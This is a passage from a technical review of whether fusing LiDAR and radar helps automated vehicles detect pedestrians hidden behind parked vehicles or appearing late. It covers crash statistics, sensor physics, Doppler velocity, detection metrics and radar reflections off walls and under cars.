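# Radar and LiDAR fusion for hidden road users in automated driving: the safety argument and the evidence

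## Hidden road users, LiDAR, radar and the safety claim

Automated vehicles usually detect the people and vehicles around them with some mix of cameras, radar and LiDAR, which measures distance by timing laser pulses. These sensors work mainly along straight lines, so a parked van, a hedge or a queue of cars can hide a pedestrian until the vehicle has very little time to brake. One argument for combining LiDAR with radar is that together they should miss fewer hidden people, or detect them sooner, than either would alone.

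Occlusion is the blocking of a sensor's direct view by something in between. When a child is about to walk out from between parked vehicles into the path of an approaching car, a van may block the sensors' direct view of every part of the child, which is full occlusion. Behind a lower car, the child's head may show above the bonnet, which is partial occlusion. When the child steps clear a moment later, a collision may be less than a second away. A road user who comes into direct view that late is a late-appearing object.

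In *From Data to Road Safety Advancing Car-to-Pedestrian AEB Test Scenarios*, Petersson, Ryrberg and colleagues analysed 471 reconstructed German crashes in which a car and a pedestrian were moving in straight lines on crossing paths. Where the pedestrian came from the right, the car averaged about 37 km/h two seconds before impact and the pedestrian 7 km/h. At those speeds, a pedestrian who comes into view 1.5 metres from the car's path enters that path about 0.8 seconds later, after the car has travelled about eight metres.

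The same child can pass through all these states within two seconds, but each poses a different problem for a sensor. A partially occluded child returns little direct signal, and a fully occluded child returns none. A child who appears late returns plenty of signal, but there is little time to use it. A result for one case is therefore weak evidence about the others.

Whether an object counts as hidden also depends on the sensor. *On Assumptions with Respect to Occlusions in Urban Environments* (2023) notes that the shape of the space hidden by parked vehicles depends on how many sensors the car has, where they are mounted and what it is driving past. Even a small hidden space can hold a child. A LiDAR on the roof may have a clear line of sight to a person's head when a radar in the bumper does not, but the radar is further forward and so has an earlier view round a corner. Research datasets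 also differ in how they define and grade partial occlusion, as *Prediction of Occluded Pedestrians in Road Scenes using Human-like Reasoning* (2024) notes.

### How often something blocks the view

Much of the detailed crash data comes from Germany. The Björn Steiger Stiftung's *PKW–Fußgänger-Unfälle in Deutschland* reports that 406 pedestrians died on German roads in 2025, 14% of all road deaths there. The share of pedestrian crashes that involve an obstacle in the line of sight is less certain. Published figures range from 6% to 41%, depending on the source and what was counted.

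Palffy, Kooij and Gavrila (2023), in *Detecting Darting Out Pedestrians With Occlusion Aware Sensor Fusion*, cite a 2014 German study by Bartels and Liers in which 26% of the crossing-pedestrian accidents analysed involved some form of visual occlusion.

Newer figures are higher. Petersson and colleagues examined 1,017 straight-crossing crashes from 2003 to 2022 in GIDAS, a German database of in-depth crash investigations. Something obstructed the view in 41% of them (16% with the pedestrian coming from the left and 25% from the right). In Swedish insurance records from 2019 to 2024, the share was 37% of the crashes for which the pedestrian's direction was known. In another 23%, it was unclear from the records whether anything had obstructed the view. Straight crossings make up about half of all car-to-pedestrian crashes (52% in the weighted German data), so obstructed straight crossings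 alone would be roughly a fifth of the total.

Petersson and colleagues also reviewed 140 crashes individually and found an obstruction in 67. Moving or temporarily stopped vehicles accounted for 32 of these and parked vehicles for 12. The rest involved buildings, vegetation, signs and fences. The team did not select the crashes at random, so the counts do not show how common each type of obstruction is in general, but they do suggest that the standard example of a parked car covers only part of the problem. Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates new cars for safety, already runs a test in which a child steps out from behind parked vehicles. According to Petersson and colleagues, its protocols still do not cover obstructing vehicles on the opposite side of the road.

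Police statistics give much lower shares. *Causes of accidents involving personal injury* (2025), from the German federal statistical office Destatis, lists 8,191 faults by pedestrians crossing the road in 2024. In 1,432 of them, about 17%, the pedestrian had suddenly emerged from behind an obstacle. These figures cover only improper behaviour by pedestrians, so they leave out crashes in which police faulted only the driver. The factsheet *Reported road casualties in Great Britain* (2025) reports that police recorded a view obscured by stationary or parked vehicles for 6% of the vehicles in fatal or serious pedestrian collisions between 2020 and 2024. It warns that such factors reflect an officer's opinion, often formed without an extensive investigation.

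Official German statistics linked 5% of injury accidents involving pedestrians and cyclists to parked vehicles. *Parkende Autos gefährden Sicherheit von Fußgängern und Radfahrern* (2020), from the insurers' accident research body, UDV, found a share of 18% after UDV read the descriptions of a large sample of accidents. The official category had left out accidents in which the parked vehicle was not directly involved. Schreiber (2022) puts these indirect cases at 56% of parking-related accidents, and UDV's *Accident risk of parking for pedestrians and cyclists* attributes most of them to blocked views. Views blocked by parked vehicles are therefore a factor in under a tenth of urban pedestrian and cyclist injury accidents.

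*Overcoming the Fear of the Dark* (2023) cites a figure of up to about 33% for the share of fatal crashes in Germany that involved an occlusion over two decades. *Safety Challenges for Autonomous Vehicles in the Absence of Connectivity* (2020) points out that the standard American classification of pre-crash scenarios does not specify whether an occlusion contributed, so it provides no equivalent figure.

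In-depth investigations deserve more weight than police tallies, and they suggest that an obstruction was present in between a quarter and two fifths of crashes involving pedestrians crossing the road. The obstruction did not necessarily cause the crash. The databases also mostly describe what blocked a human driver's view, and a car's sensors are mounted in different places from the driver's eyes.

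### What LiDAR and radar measure

A LiDAR sends out short laser pulses and times their return. A pulse that comes back after 200 nanoseconds has travelled 60 metres, so the surface it hit is 30 metres away. Repeating this in many directions produces a point cloud, a dense set of 3D points on the visible surfaces around the vehicle. Most LiDARs do not measure velocity, so the vehicle's software has to infer it by comparing successive scans.

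Radar sends out radio waves. Conventional automotive radar measures range, horizontal angle and radial velocity, the part of an object's velocity that points towards or away from the sensor. It obtains this velocity from the Doppler shift, the change in frequency that motion causes in the returning wave. 4D radar adds the vertical angle, so each return has a position in three dimensions as well as a radial velocity. The angular figures below are typical and vary by product.

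| | LiDAR | Conventional radar | 4D radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | Range, horizontal and vertical angle | Range and horizontal angle | Range, horizontal and vertical angle |
| Velocity | Usually inferred from successive scans | Measured directly, radial part only | Measured directly, radial part only |
| Typical horizontal resolution | 0.1–0.2° | 3° or more | 1–2° |
| Width of that angle at 30 m | 5–10 cm | 1.5 m or more | 0.5–1 m |

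A pedestrian is about half a metre wide. At 30 metres, a LiDAR can place several columns of points across the body, enough to suggest a human outline, while a 4D radar may get only one or two returns. A conventional radar may be unable to separate a pedestrian from the corner of a parked car by angle, and can then tell them apart only by a difference in range or velocity.

The review *4D Radar Perception Algorithms for Autonomous Driving* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar comparison. 4D radar point clouds are typically sparser and less complete than those of LiDAR, but radar reaches further, measures radial velocity directly and works better in bad weather. The review also notes that radar's Doppler measurement does not capture motion across the line of sight, and that reflections, clutter and interference can produce false returns or suppress real ones. LiDAR also produces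 false returns. Recordings reproduced in *Sensing and Machine Learning for Automotive Perception* (Pandharipande, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) show snowflakes filling the LiDAR image with dense clouds of spurious points.

Neither LiDAR nor radar can measure through a car. LiDAR's laser light has a wavelength of around a thousandth of a millimetre, and painted metal reflects or absorbs it at the surface. Automotive radar waves are about 4 millimetres long. They pass through thin plastic, which is why manufacturers can put a radar behind a bumper, but sheet metal reflects them. They also bend too little around a parked car to be useful, because the car is roughly a thousand times longer than the wave. Radar can sometimes reach a hidden person indirectly, by bouncing off another surface or travelling beneath the parked car, but these indirect returns are weaker and less frequent than direct ones.

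### Combining the readings, and scoring the result

Sensor fusion combines data from several sensors into one estimate of what is present and where. Engineers can merge the raw data, such as LiDAR and radar points, before any detector runs. They can also use a neural network to turn each sensor's data into features, which are intermediate numerical descriptions of the scene, and merge those. Or they can run a complete detector on each sensor's data and merge the detections.

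The choice of when to fuse matters especially for hidden people. Suppose a child's head shows above a car bonnet 25 metres away. The LiDAR gets four points from it, too few for its detector to report a person. The radar gets one faint moving return from the same spot, which its detector also rejects. A system that fuses finished detections then has nothing to combine. Fusing earlier gives a single detector both the four points and the radar return, which together may be enough for it to report a person.

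However, early fusion requires the sensors to be precisely aligned in space and time, and a fault in one can corrupt the joint result. Fusing each sensor's finished detections instead keeps the two channels separate and easier to test. Even "raw" radar data has usually been filtered. The usual processing discards every response below a threshold before it outputs any points, so, as Wu and colleagues explain, a network that works on those points never receives the weaker responses.

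A detector can fail to report an object that is present (a missed detection) or report one that is not there (a false alarm). Detectors attach a confidence score to each report, and designers choose the threshold score above which the vehicle acts on a report. For example, if a set of recordings contains 100 pedestrians, a detector with a strict threshold might make 60 reports, of which 57 are correct. Its precision, the share of reports that are correct, is 95%, and its recall, the share of pedestrians it finds, is 57%. With a looser threshold, it might make 110 reports, of which 80 are correct, raising recall to 80% but lowering precision to 73%.

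Average precision (AP) condenses this trade-off into one number. Researchers vary the threshold, plot precision *p* against recall *r*, and take the area under the curve:

AP = 100 × ∫₀¹ *p*(*r*) d*r*

A perfect detector has an average precision (AP) of 100, and mAP is the mean AP over object classes such as cars, cyclists and pedestrians. A detection counts as correct only if its box overlaps the true box enough, or lies close enough to it, and the threshold varies between benchmarks.

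AP is a reasonable summary of general detection but a poor measure of how well a system detects the child behind the van. If 20 of 1,000 pedestrians in a test set are almost completely hidden, finding all 20 instead of none raises recall by only two percentage points. AP also doesn't directly account for time. Detecting someone three tenths of a second sooner adds only a few correct frames, but the important measure on the road is lead time, which is how much earlier one system detects the person than another does, or than the person comes into view.

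### The safety claim in four steps

"Fusing LiDAR and radar makes automated driving safer around hidden road users" is really a chain of claims:

1. LiDAR and radar carry complementary information about road users who are hidden or appear late.
2. Fusion turns that information into fewer missed detections, or into earlier ones.
3. The vehicle acts on those detections in time.
4. Fewer people are hurt.

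Each step needs a different kind of test. For step 1, researchers can record the same hidden person with both sensors. For step 2, they can run a fused detector and single-sensor detectors on identical recordings. Step 3 needs a simulator or a test track, because the result also depends on the vehicle's planner and brakes. Only injury records from many kilometres of driving can settle step 4, and only if the vehicles compared differ in little besides their sensors.

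Success at one step does not guarantee success at the next. *OnCue* (2026), a simulation study of driving under occlusion, illustrates this with two planners. IDM-base hit the pedestrian in all 16 tests that left it half a second to respond, but in at most 20% of tests when it had 1.5 seconds or more. Earlier detection could therefore help that planner considerably. LatentDriver kept a high collision rate even when the simulation removed the occlusion from its input, so better sensors would have helped it little. The pedestrian could also become geometrically visible before appearing in LatentDriver's input, so the planner could not always respond as soon as the line of sight was clear.

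Most people who make the safety claim make only part of it. In *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022), Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, calls occlusion by parked or double-parked vehicles a potentially challenging scenario. Waymo says it is more of a concern in San Francisco and Phoenix than in the Chandler area, where there is less street parking. The company added tests for it, including one in which a pedestrian jumps from the back of a box truck. In describing the problem, Waymo does not credit any pair of sensors with solving it.

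Pandharipande and colleagues, who include employees of the chipmakers NXP and Infineon and the carmaker Renault, make the link to injuries. They write that high-quality, robust perception is needed to reduce accidents and deaths caused by human error. This is step 4 stated for perception in general, as a motivation for research. It would apply equally to better cameras, and developers disagree about whether cameras alone could be enough.

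Wu and colleagues describe LiDAR and radar as complementary, comparing LiDAR's denser geometry with radar's range, velocity measurement and resilience to weather. All of these strengths could help with a partly hidden pedestrian, but a sensor that works well in fog does not necessarily work well at detecting a pedestrian behind a van.

Palffy and colleagues come closest to making the full argument. They address pedestrians who step out from behind parked vehicles, report earlier detection when radar is added, and conclude that "precious time is gained to initiate emergency braking or steering". But they fused radar with a stereo camera rather than LiDAR. Their average gain of 0.26 seconds is over the camera alone, and LiDAR might have provided some of that gain without radar. They consider their method suitable for adding LiDAR, which is plausible given its design, but they did not measure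 how much earlier that combination would detect pedestrians.

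## How LiDAR shape and radar velocity reveal partly hidden and late-appearing objects

Suppose a pedestrian stands at the rear corner of a parked van, 20 metres ahead, and the van hides all but a strip of the body 0.2 metres wide and 0.5 metres high. A LiDAR that takes a reading every 0.1° horizontally and 0.2° vertically places points on the strip 3.5 cm apart horizontally and 7 cm apart vertically. About six columns and seven rows fit, so the strip returns roughly 40 points. At 40 metres, it would return about ten.

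Forty LiDAR points are enough to detect a solid object beside the van and locate it within a few centimetres, but they may not identify it as a person, because a narrow strip of coat is shaped much like a post or a tree trunk.

Radar locates the same strip far less precisely. The research radar used in *Seeing Around Street Corners* (Scheiner, Kraus and colleagues, 2019) could separate two objects if they were 1.8° apart in angle or 0.15 metres apart in range. At 20 metres, 1.8° spans 0.63 metres, three times the strip's width. If the van's corner is at nearly the same range as the pedestrian, both fall into one radar cell. The van usually returns a much stronger signal, so a radar using position alone may report only the van. But if the pedestrian is moving, the radar can separate the two by velocity.

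### How radar measures velocity

For an object approaching at radial velocity v, the Doppler shift is

f = 2v/λ

where λ is the wavelength. The factor of two is there because the motion shortens both the outward and the return path. A 77 GHz radar has a wavelength of 3.9 millimetres, so a person walking straight towards it at 1.5 m/s shifts the frequency by about 770 Hz, or one part in a hundred million.

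To measure such a small shift, the radar sends a rapid series of chirps (short frequency sweeps) and tracks how the echo's phase changes from one chirp to the next. A longer series lets the radar distinguish smaller differences in velocity, because its velocity resolution is the wavelength λ divided by twice the duration of the series. Scheiner and colleagues used a radar that takes 22.6 milliseconds per measurement, which gives a resolution of 0.087 m/s.

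Phase repeats after each full turn, so a fast object can produce the same reading as a slow one, and software has to choose among the possible velocities. In *RadarOSV* (2026), a radar-only perception system, a neural network that estimated objects' radial velocities directly had an average error of 0.82 m/s. Combining its estimate with the measured Doppler shift to choose among 13 candidate velocities cut the error to 0.51 m/s.

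### Subtracting the vehicle's own motion

Radar on a moving car measures a closing speed even for stationary objects ahead. If the car is travelling at speed u, a stationary object at angle θ from the direction of travel closes at u cos θ. Software subtracts this from the measured closing speed to get the object's own radial velocity.

For example, a car travelling at 10 m/s approaches a van parked 15 metres ahead and 3 metres to the side. The distance to the van shrinks at 9.81 m/s. The distance to a pedestrian beside the van, walking towards the car's path at 1.5 m/s, shrinks at 10.10 m/s. Subtracting the car's own motion leaves 0 m/s for the van and 0.29 m/s for the pedestrian, a difference that a single radar frame can reveal.

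The subtraction requires an accurate value for the car's own velocity, which can come from its wheels, inertial sensors or the radar itself. Since most radar returns on a street usually come from stationary surfaces, software can look for the car velocity that fits the most returns and treat those that fit badly as moving objects. Srivastava, Grover and colleagues (2026) point out in *Image Frame Dynamic Object Segmentation and Ego Motion Estimation* that this is somewhat circular, because the software needs stationary points to find the car's motion and needs the car's motion to find stationary points. Their radar-camera method estimated the car's velocity better after filtering out moving points, but it marked the moving parts of the image poorly, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 34%.

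Errors in this step carry over to the objects' velocities. *RadarOSV* reports that refining the estimate of the car's speed cut the average error in that speed from 0.43 to 0.16 m/s, and the error in objects' radial velocity from 0.62 to 0.51 m/s. Even an error of 0.51 m/s is larger than the pedestrian's 0.29 m/s. However, an error in the car's speed affects the van and the pedestrian almost equally, so the difference between their velocities can still be detectable even when both absolute values are wrong.

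The car's motion can also shift the range a radar measures. *Do Spinning Radar Doppler Velocity Measurements Improve Vehicle Detection and Tracking?* (2026) corrected for this shift on a rotating radar, without LiDAR, and raised mAP by up to 2.4 points.

### One frame or several

Inferring motion from pulsed LiDAR takes at least two scans. At ten scans per second, a common rate, a pedestrian walking at 1.5 m/s moves 15 cm between scans. LiDAR is easily precise enough to detect that movement, but the software must first work out which points belong to the same object. Partial occlusion makes this harder. As the car advances, more of the pedestrian comes into view past the van, so the centre of the visible part shifts even if the pedestrian is standing still.

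When an object appears late, the vehicle has no earlier scans of it to compare with the current one. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2020) used this case in *RadarNet* to argue for adding radar to LiDAR. They write that if a child runs out from behind something, the vehicle needs to estimate the child's velocity from a single measurement cycle, which LiDAR and cameras often cannot do accurately.

Radar can also pick up a pattern specific to walking. A foot is almost stationary while on the ground, then swings forward at up to about three times the walking speed. Each step therefore spreads the Doppler shifts around that of the torso, an effect called micro-Doppler. A post does not produce this pattern, so detecting it could help show that the 40 LiDAR points belong to a person.

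The micro-Doppler pattern, the spread of speeds radar measures from a walking person's moving limbs, is less useful for detecting hidden people than visible ones. A step takes about half a second, so one 22.6-millisecond measurement captures the spread of speeds at one moment but not the rhythm of the walk. Parked cars also tend to hide the legs. If only a child's head and shoulders show above a bonnet, most of the pattern is missing from the signal that reflects directly back to the radar.

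### The problem with sideways motion

A pedestrian stepping into the road moves mostly across the radar's line of sight, so little of the motion is radial. For someone walking at speed v straight towards the car's path, at a distance x ahead and d to the side, the radial part is

v × d / √(x² + d²)

| Pedestrian's speed | Distance ahead | Distance to the side | Radial part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 m/s (walking) | 15 m | 3 m | 0.29 m/s |
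| 1.5 m/s (walking) | 30 m | 1 m | 0.05 m/s |
| 3 m/s (running) | 15 m | 3 m | 0.59 m/s |
| 3 m/s (running) | 30 m | 1 m | 0.10 m/s |

The velocity of 0.05 m/s in the second row is below the research radar's resolution of 0.087 m/s, so that radar could not use velocity to separate the pedestrian from a parked car in the same cell. A radar might still measure the pedestrian's motion if no other object were in the cell, because it can measure one object's velocity more precisely than it can separate two objects by velocity. Yang and colleagues list a velocity accuracy of 0.1 km/h, or about 0.03 m/s.

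The geometry is somewhat more favourable for pedestrians on a collision course with the car. If both keep a constant speed, the ratio of d to x stays the same throughout the approach, and so does the radial part of the pedestrian's velocity. For a car at 10 m/s, the radial part is 0.22 m/s for a pedestrian walking at 1.5 m/s and 0.86 m/s for a child running at 3 m/s. By contrast, the walking pedestrian in the second row would be about 3.5 metres past the radar's line of travel when the same car arrived, unless they slowed down or stopped.

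These signals are small, and the data is noisy. In *MoRAL*, Peng, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried classing every radar point with a radial velocity above 1 m/s as moving, but noise and indirect returns led the rule to mislabel many stationary background points. A lower threshold would mislabel more of them, but the 1 m/s threshold would miss every pedestrian in the table, since their radial velocities are all below it.

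Wu and colleagues describe three ways of recovering sideways motion: following the object over time, using geometry, or adding other sensors. Following the object over time loses the advantage of needing only one frame. Yang and colleagues used geometry. Their system estimates an object's direction of travel, mainly from LiDAR, then divides the radial velocity by the cosine of the angle between that direction and the line of sight. This division multiplies any error in the radial velocity by five for the pedestrian 15 metres ahead and 3 metres to the side, and by 30 for the one 30 metres ahead and 1 metre to the side.

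A second radar measures the same object from a slightly different angle. *Stereo 4D Radar for 3D Object Detection* (2026), which proposes estimating objects' absolute velocity, criticises most existing 4D radar methods for treating Doppler as complete motion information. But the velocity readings from two radars on one car differ only slightly. With radars 1.5 metres apart, the difference is 0.15 m/s for a pedestrian crossing at 1.5 m/s about 15 metres ahead.

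### Experiments that add radar velocity

RadarNet was an early test of what radar velocity adds to a LiDAR detector. Yang and colleagues first gave the detector a map of radar returns, marked as moving or stationary, alongside the LiDAR points. After detection, they matched the radar velocities to the detected objects to correct each object's estimated velocity.

On nuScenes, a public driving dataset, the first stage raised average precision (AP) by 0.3 points for cars and 1.9 for motorcycles. With both stages, the error in estimated velocity fell by 14% for cars and 15% for motorcycles. On the team's own dataset, which had better radars, the velocity error fell by 19%. So radar helped much more with estimating vehicles' velocity than with detecting them.

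The argument for RadarNet included the example of a running child, but the experiments covered only vehicles. The detector also received LiDAR data from the previous half second, so the tests did not show how well it worked with a single cycle. A simpler version with hand-written matching rules gained almost nothing for objects moving more than 10° away from the line of sight or slower than 3 m/s. A pedestrian walking across the road usually meets both conditions. The learned version did better in all the conditions tested, but in the examples the team inspected, it tended to ignore radar when an object was moving almost sideways.

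*LiRaNet* (Shah, Huang and colleagues, 2020) added radar to a system that predicts where road users will go next. Prediction error fell by 52% for objects with high acceleration. Radar may therefore help predict the path of a child who suddenly starts to run, but the figure is not specific to pedestrians.

Several newer experiments use View-of-Delft, a dataset of about 8,600 frames of LiDAR, 4D radar and camera data recorded mostly in urban traffic. Most of its pedestrians and cyclists are moving and most of its cars are stationary, so motion is an unusually good clue to what an object is.

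*ELMAR* (Peng, Tang and colleagues, 2025) argues that motion should make partially occluded objects easier to distinguish from the background. It also shows that raw velocities are unreliable, because some radar points on moving objects have zero velocity and some on stationary objects have nonzero velocity. It therefore trains a module to predict whether each point belongs to a moving object, using the features and velocities of the points in a single radar frame. During training, every point inside a moving object's box counts as moving, whatever its measured velocity, so the module learns to use the surrounding points to correct misleading readings.

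The motion module raised AP for pedestrians and cyclists but lowered it for cars. The detector's other new module, which compares the boxes predicted from LiDAR and radar, raised mAP by 3.3 points when added alone, compared with 1.7 for the motion module. Adding the motion module to an existing LiDAR-radar detector, CM-FA, improved the overall score but reduced AP for pedestrians.

The table shows how AP across the whole annotated area of View-of-Delft changed when researchers added each component. *MutualForce* (2025) tested using radial velocity to guide LiDAR processing. MoRAL's two modules correct for object movement between radar frames and use motion to direct attention within the LiDAR data.

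| Component added | Pedestrians | Cyclists | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radial velocity, *MutualForce* | +8.1 | +2.5 | not given |
| Motion module, Peng and colleagues (ELMAR) | +2.7 | +3.8 | −1.4 |
| The same module in CM-FA | −1.3 | +1.1 | +2.1 |
| Two motion modules, Peng and colleagues (MoRAL) | +0.9 | +1.5 | +0.9 |

Detection improved more for cyclists than for pedestrians in three of the four rows. That would fit the geometry, since cyclists often ride along the road, toward or away from the radar, while pedestrians often cross it. But with MutualForce, detection improved much more for pedestrians. All four results also come from one dataset and one research group, at the Technical University of Munich and the radar chipmaker Infineon. The components in ELMAR and MoRAL use velocity but also add network capacity and training labels for motion, so their gains can't be attributed to the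 Doppler measurement alone.

*ESAFusion* (Ma, Hu and colleagues, 2026), by an independent group, reports a smaller effect on the same dataset. Adding a component that summarises the radial velocity, reflectivity and number of radar points in each grid cell raised mAP by about 0.6 points. Radar velocities, with the car's own motion subtracted, were also higher on average for correct detections than for false ones.

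The two sensors' readings were also hard to match in their data, as about half of the grid cells with a radar return contained no LiDAR point. Of the such cells that fell on pedestrians, though, 94% had a LiDAR point in a neighbouring cell. A detector that requires both readings in the same cell would therefore miss many useful pairs.

A detector built around Doppler does not always score higher. *Doppler-Aware LiDAR-RADAR Fusion for Weather-Robust 3D Detection* (Chae, Park and colleagues, 2025) uses Doppler to highlight moving regions in both the radar and the LiDAR data. In the paper's supplement, its detector scores 74.8 for 3D detection on another dataset, K-Radar, at the looser of two overlap thresholds, while L4DR, a LiDAR-radar detector that concentrates on removing noise, scores 78.0. The Doppler-based detector scores higher than L4DR when the comparison uses only the boxes' outlines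 from above.

None of these ablations gives separate scores for partially occluded people or for objects that have just appeared. Researchers could measure how well a system detects newly visible pedestrians by using existing recordings and scoring each pedestrian only in the first few frames after they come into view. The overall scores are a poor substitute because they include many pedestrians who have been visible for some time. For example, MoRAL's AP for pedestrians rose from 67.3 with one radar frame to 69.7 with five, but a child who has just stepped out has no earlier frames in direct view. ELMAR's motion module needs only one radar frame, which makes it the better design for this case, but the paper does not test it on newly visible pedestrians.

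### LiDAR that measures velocity itself

Frequency-modulated (FMCW) LiDAR applies the principle of Doppler radar to laser light. It sends a continuous beam whose frequency sweeps up and down, and compares the returning light with the light it is sending to measure the range and radial velocity of every point. At a typical wavelength of 1.55 micrometres, the Doppler shift is about 2,500 times larger than in a 77 GHz radar. In principle, the sensor can therefore match the research radar's velocity resolution in about nine microseconds instead of 22.6 milliseconds.

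In the van example, each of the 40 LiDAR points on the pedestrian would have its own velocity measurement, so the software would not have to work out whether a radar return from a cell 0.63 metres wide came from the pedestrian or the van. Like radar, this LiDAR measures only the radial part of velocity, so it still would not measure sideways motion directly.

The closest test to a child stepping out is in *4DLidarOpen* (2026), which compares detection with and without the velocity channel. When a pedestrian darted out, the detector with velocity found them in the first frame and the one without it in the second. For a rolling traffic cone, detection came in the first frame with velocity and the eighth without. At ten frames per second, velocity would make detection 0.1 seconds earlier for the pedestrian and 0.7 seconds earlier for the cone. A car travelling at 37 km/h covers about a metre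 in 0.1 seconds. With only one example of each event, the comparison shows that velocity can make detection earlier, but not how often or by how much.

*AevaScenes* (2026) provides broader evidence, but for distant pedestrians rather than hidden ones. Without velocity, four single-frame detectors found essentially no moving pedestrians at long range. Adding velocity raised one detector's AP to 42 and another's to 12, while the other two stayed near zero. When the detectors could use five frames, adding velocity raised the best one's AP for moving pedestrians only from 24 to 30. Velocity therefore helped that detector most when it had no history, as with a pedestrian who has just appeared. Distant pedestrians also return few points, as partially occluded ones do, but nothing blocks the view of them and no parked car is right beside them to confuse the detector.

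These results support measuring velocity directly, but they weaken the case for using radar to do it, because a single FMCW LiDAR can measure velocity at much finer angular resolution. Both experiments compared this LiDAR with and without velocity, so they don't show whether it would outperform a pulsed LiDAR combined with a 4D radar. Radar would keep its advantages in fog and in receiving indirect returns, but neither would help much with a pedestrian who is partly visible on a clear day.

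## How radar reflections can reveal fully hidden objects

When a van completely hides a child, neither radar nor LiDAR can get a direct return from the child, even with finer LiDAR resolution or better Doppler measurement. Both can still receive an indirect return reflected off another surface. Very little LiDAR light returns this way, but much more of the radar signal does, because a house wall reflects radar waves roughly as a mirror would.

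### Why a wall acts as a mirror for radar

A surface acts as a mirror if its bumps are small compared with the wavelength. One rule of thumb puts the limit at an eighth of the wavelength for waves arriving head-on. For a 77 GHz radar, the limit is about half a millimetre, so glass, smooth concrete and car doors all act as mirrors. For a LiDAR with a wavelength of 0.9 micrometres, it is about a ten-thousandth of a millimetre. Window panes and glossy paint come close to that, but plaster, brick and concrete scatter the light in every direction. *Seeing through boxes* (2026), which reconstructs hidden objects from radar signals, relies on the same difference between how surfaces reflect radar and light.

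The radar return also weakens more slowly than the LiDAR return as a hidden person moves away from the wall, because the wall reflects radar like a mirror but scatters light. In the model that Scheiner and colleagues use, a reflected radar wave keeps spreading as if it had travelled straight ahead, so the strength of its return falls with the fourth power of the whole distance from radar to wall to person. Scattered light starts spreading afresh at the wall, so its return falls with the fourth power of the distance between the wall and the person alone. If the sensor is 10 metres from the wall and the person's distance from the wall grows from 10 to 20 metres, the LiDAR return drops to a sixteenth of its former strength and the radar return to about a fifth. The LiDAR return is also much weaker to begin with, because only a small part of the light scattered by the wall heads towards the person.

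Scheiner and colleagues concluded that laser methods of the time could cover only scenes a few metres across, even with lasers a thousand times above the eye-safety limit. In *Imaging Hidden Objects with Consumer LiDAR via Motion Induced Sampling*, Somasundaram, Young and colleagues (2026) tracked hidden objects with a much cheaper, smartphone-grade LiDAR by combining many frames that were individually too weak to use. They covered most of the objects in retroreflective material, which sends light back towards its source, so the signal falls with the square of distance rather than the fourth power. Tracking also worked with ordinary matt objects, but less well. The method requires the object's approximate shape in advance and a device aimed at a nearby wall. It is still far from being able to find an unknown child 20 metres down a street, so radar remains the practical sensor for that task.

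### The route under a parked vehicle

Radar waves can pass through the gap between a vehicle's floor and the road, reflect off the road surface and reach whatever is on the far side. *See Through Vehicles* (He, Meng and colleagues, 2024) used this path to detect vehicles completely hidden behind another vehicle. A hidden vehicle appears in the radar data as a mirror image below the road, and its returns are weak and unstable. Over eight consecutive frames, the points jumped between different parts of the hidden vehicle's body and sometimes split into several clusters. The software therefore accumulates small clusters over several frames before grouping them as one vehicle.

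Detection depends heavily on where the radar is mounted. He, Meng and colleagues tested heights between 0.25 and 0.40 metres for *mmOVD+*, an extended version of the system, and found that the signal from the hidden vehicle fell sharply as the radar was raised. They chose 0.25 metres, the lowest height that did not interfere with driving. The blocking vehicle's tyres also stop the waves. Using two radars on each side of the car, spaced so that a tyre rarely blocked both, raised detection accuracy by more than 20% over one, while a third radar added only 1.2%.

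Unlike most systems for detecting hidden objects, this one has been tested in traffic, over 324 km of crowded roads at up to 70 km/h. The extended version detected 93.8% of the occlusions with a false alarm rate of 2.4%, compared with 92% and 4% for the original. This shows that a moving car can use indirect returns at ordinary traffic speeds. But the hidden objects were vehicles, typically driving beside the vehicle that hid them, and the smallest in the controlled tests was an electric moped. A pedestrian reflects much less radar energy. The system uses no LiDAR, which its designers consider an advantage over methods that need a second sensor to model the reflecting surfaces.

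If a pedestrian is behind a parked car, radar waves passing under the car would mostly reach the feet and lower legs. These are a small target, but the feet are the fastest-moving part of a walking body. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Darting-out Target Detection with NLOS Signals for Vehicle MIMO mmWave Radar*, proposed using the ground reflection to track a person darting out from behind a parked vehicle, both while hidden and after coming into view. Kim, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Radar-Based NLoS Pedestrian Localization for Darting-Out Scenarios Near Parked Vehicles*, object that this method assumes a single parked vehicle with plenty of free space behind it. On a street with a full row of parked cars, people usually step out from between two of them.

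### Off a wall, with LiDAR to find the mirror

The other route runs sideways, off a building or the flank of another car. Scheiner and colleagues built the best-known system of this kind, presented in 2020, and it gives LiDAR and radar clearly separate jobs:

1. The LiDAR finds the mirror. Software turns its points into a map seen from above, with cells of one centimetre, fits straight lines to them and discards any line shorter than a metre.
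2. The radar records each return at the distance and angle from which it seems to come. A filter cuts tens of millions of raw responses to fewer than 10,000 points.
3. Software looks for moving points that seem to lie beyond a wall, on a line of sight that crosses the wall between its two ends. It treats these as reflections.
4. It folds each such point back across the wall to the place where the object must really be.
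5. A neural network takes the points from the current frame and several earlier ones, and draws a box around each pedestrian or cyclist.

Suppose the radar is at (0, 0), with the first coordinate measuring metres to the right and the second metres ahead. A smooth wall runs along the right-hand side of the street at x = 4. The radar reports a moving object at (7, 20), three metres behind the wall. Folding it back gives

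x = 2 × 4 − 7 = 1

so the person is really at (1, 20), behind a van that blocks the straight line from the radar. The wave hit the wall about 11.4 metres ahead, passed between the van and the wall, and covered 12.1 metres to the wall and 9.1 metres from there to the person. That adds up to 21.2 metres, exactly the distance to the false position at (7, 20). The radar measured the length of the path correctly but had no way of knowing that the path had a bend in it. Without the wall's position, the return would be a ghost object, a detection at a place where no object is.

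The accuracy of the calculated position depends on how accurately the LiDAR maps the wall. If the LiDAR puts the wall at 4.1 metres instead of 4, the calculation gives x = 1.2, so a 0.1 m error in the wall becomes a 0.2 m error in the person's position. Errors in the wall's angle matter more. If the software gets the wall's direction wrong by 1° where the radar signal bounces, the person's calculated position rotates by 2° around that point, which moves it 0.32 metres at this distance. The radar's own angular resolution of 1.8° spans 0.67 metres at the end of the path, so a reasonably careful LiDAR map of the wall is not the largest source of error.

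### The assumption about direction

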